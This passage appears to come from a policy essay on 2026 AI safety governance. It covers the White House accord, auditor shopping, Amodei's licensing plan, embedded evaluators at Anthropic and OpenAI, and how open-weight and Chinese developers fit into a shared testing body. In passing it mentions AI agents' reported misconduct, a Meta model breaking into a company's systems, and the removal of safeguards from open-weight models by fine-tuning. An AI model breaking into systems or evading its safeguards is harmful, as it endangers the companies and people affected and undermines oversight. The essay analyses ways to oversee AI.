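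Britain's AI Security Institute is a better example of what public testers can do. It has published unflattering results about leading American models and a report on its own agents' misconduct. But it cannot stop a release, so its influence depends on companies wanting its help and readers taking notice.

### An accord without a shared tester

On 29 September, days after the news about SAFA, Trump announced his own agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company is to put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, hire an outside auditor to check those controls, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign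 voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

Some of the six already did much of this. Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But none of the reported steps lets one company inspect another.

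The accord's weakest point is that each company hires its own auditor. Suppose five auditing firms each have an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system. A company that asks all five and reports the most favourable answer has a 67 per cent chance of getting an unsafe system approved. A shared body could prevent this by assigning the auditors, as the regulator did in Gujarat. SAFA's planned role in setting auditors' qualifications would remove the least competent firms, but a company could still shop around among the rest.

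Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should trust self-policing so soon after the year's hacking incidents. Zuckerberg responded to similar doubts by saying the accord was only a start, and its text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

### Amodei's plan for government powers

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the law to come much sooner. In July he was already calling for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft may fly. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his agency could block model releases from its first day, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests.

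Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out legislation under which frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could stop a training run it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would give testers two or three times as long as Hassabis's 30-day review. It would also be better timed, because a dangerous model could do harm inside a company before any customer saw it, and the break-ins of 2026 all happened during tests.

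*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. This seems somewhat inconsistent with his support in July for Hassabis's proposed body, which the same companies would have paid for and helped to run. Still, large developers can afford legal compliance more easily than small ones, and Amodei's company is one of the largest. Limiting the duties to the few most capable models, as both men propose, would answer much of this objection if someone other than the largest companies set the limit.

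### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei has let evaluators in without waiting for a law. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

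OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) explains that each organisation works on an agreed range of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator embedded in a company can see things that no shared test would reveal, such as results the company chose not to report or a warning that managers ignored. Several OpenAI employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to a *New York Times* report that Duball cites. Embedded evaluators would have had a chance to hear those concerns. Placing six evaluators at each of five developers would take 30 people, close to the 24 needed for inspections on the nuclear industry's model.

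The comparison with bank examiners makes the scheme look more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away because it dislikes their conclusions, whereas METR is there by invitation. Permission to redact is also hard to police, since readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a bad result. As a simple safeguard, a third party, perhaps the shared body, could read the full text and state publicly whether each redaction was justified. Delays need a fixed limit too, given how much the long silence over false data from Montreal hurt the breast cancer group.

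METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so this arrangement is closer to a pooled one than either announcement suggests. Its staff may recognise a fault at OpenAI that they have already seen at Anthropic. They would need clear permission to warn OpenAI without exposing Anthropic.

OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require embedded evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone has to define what counts as a failure, tell the people affected and make the company fix it.

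### Cohere, Meta and the Chinese developers

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs limits but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them". His suspicion is reasonable, because SAFA's three founders would influence the benchmarks used to decide which models need a review, and later perhaps the tests that a smaller rival has to pass.

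Hassabis would reply that his framework exempts models below the frontier and is open to any developer that reaches it. But the exemption protects a small company only while its models stay behind the frontier. If Cohere caught up, it would have to follow rules that its competitors had written. An independent majority on the board would help more, especially if smaller developers and the public chose some of the members and the founding companies could not remove them.

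Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed new regulation but later signed an accord that calls for outside audits. 华尔街见闻 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, although a model that reached the threshold later could still fall under SAFA's standards. Leaving Meta out at the start would be a mistake, because one of its models broke into a real company's systems in 2026. Meta would also have good reason to reject standards it had no part in writing.

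Developers of open-weight models should have a say in running the body, and their models need a different test. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic had to in June. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. Testers should therefore examine such a model before release and with its safeguards removed. The body should report results with and without safeguards separately, because a single ranking would be unfair to an open-weight model compared with a closed rival tested with every filter on.

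Chinese developers pose the hardest membership problem. In September Musk suggested that three or four of them join OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in testing one another's models before release. None is known to have accepted. American companies already worry that rivals will copy their models, and Trump said that month that he did not want to cooperate too much with China. But the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could carry an urgent warning without giving anyone access to a model.

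Hassabis would rely on the American market instead. If a frontier model had to pass a test before release in the United States, a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to take the test too. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many countries rely on the US drug regulator's decisions. But he points out that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military without seeking American customers. A Chinese company could also publish a model's weights at home, and Americans could download them within hours.
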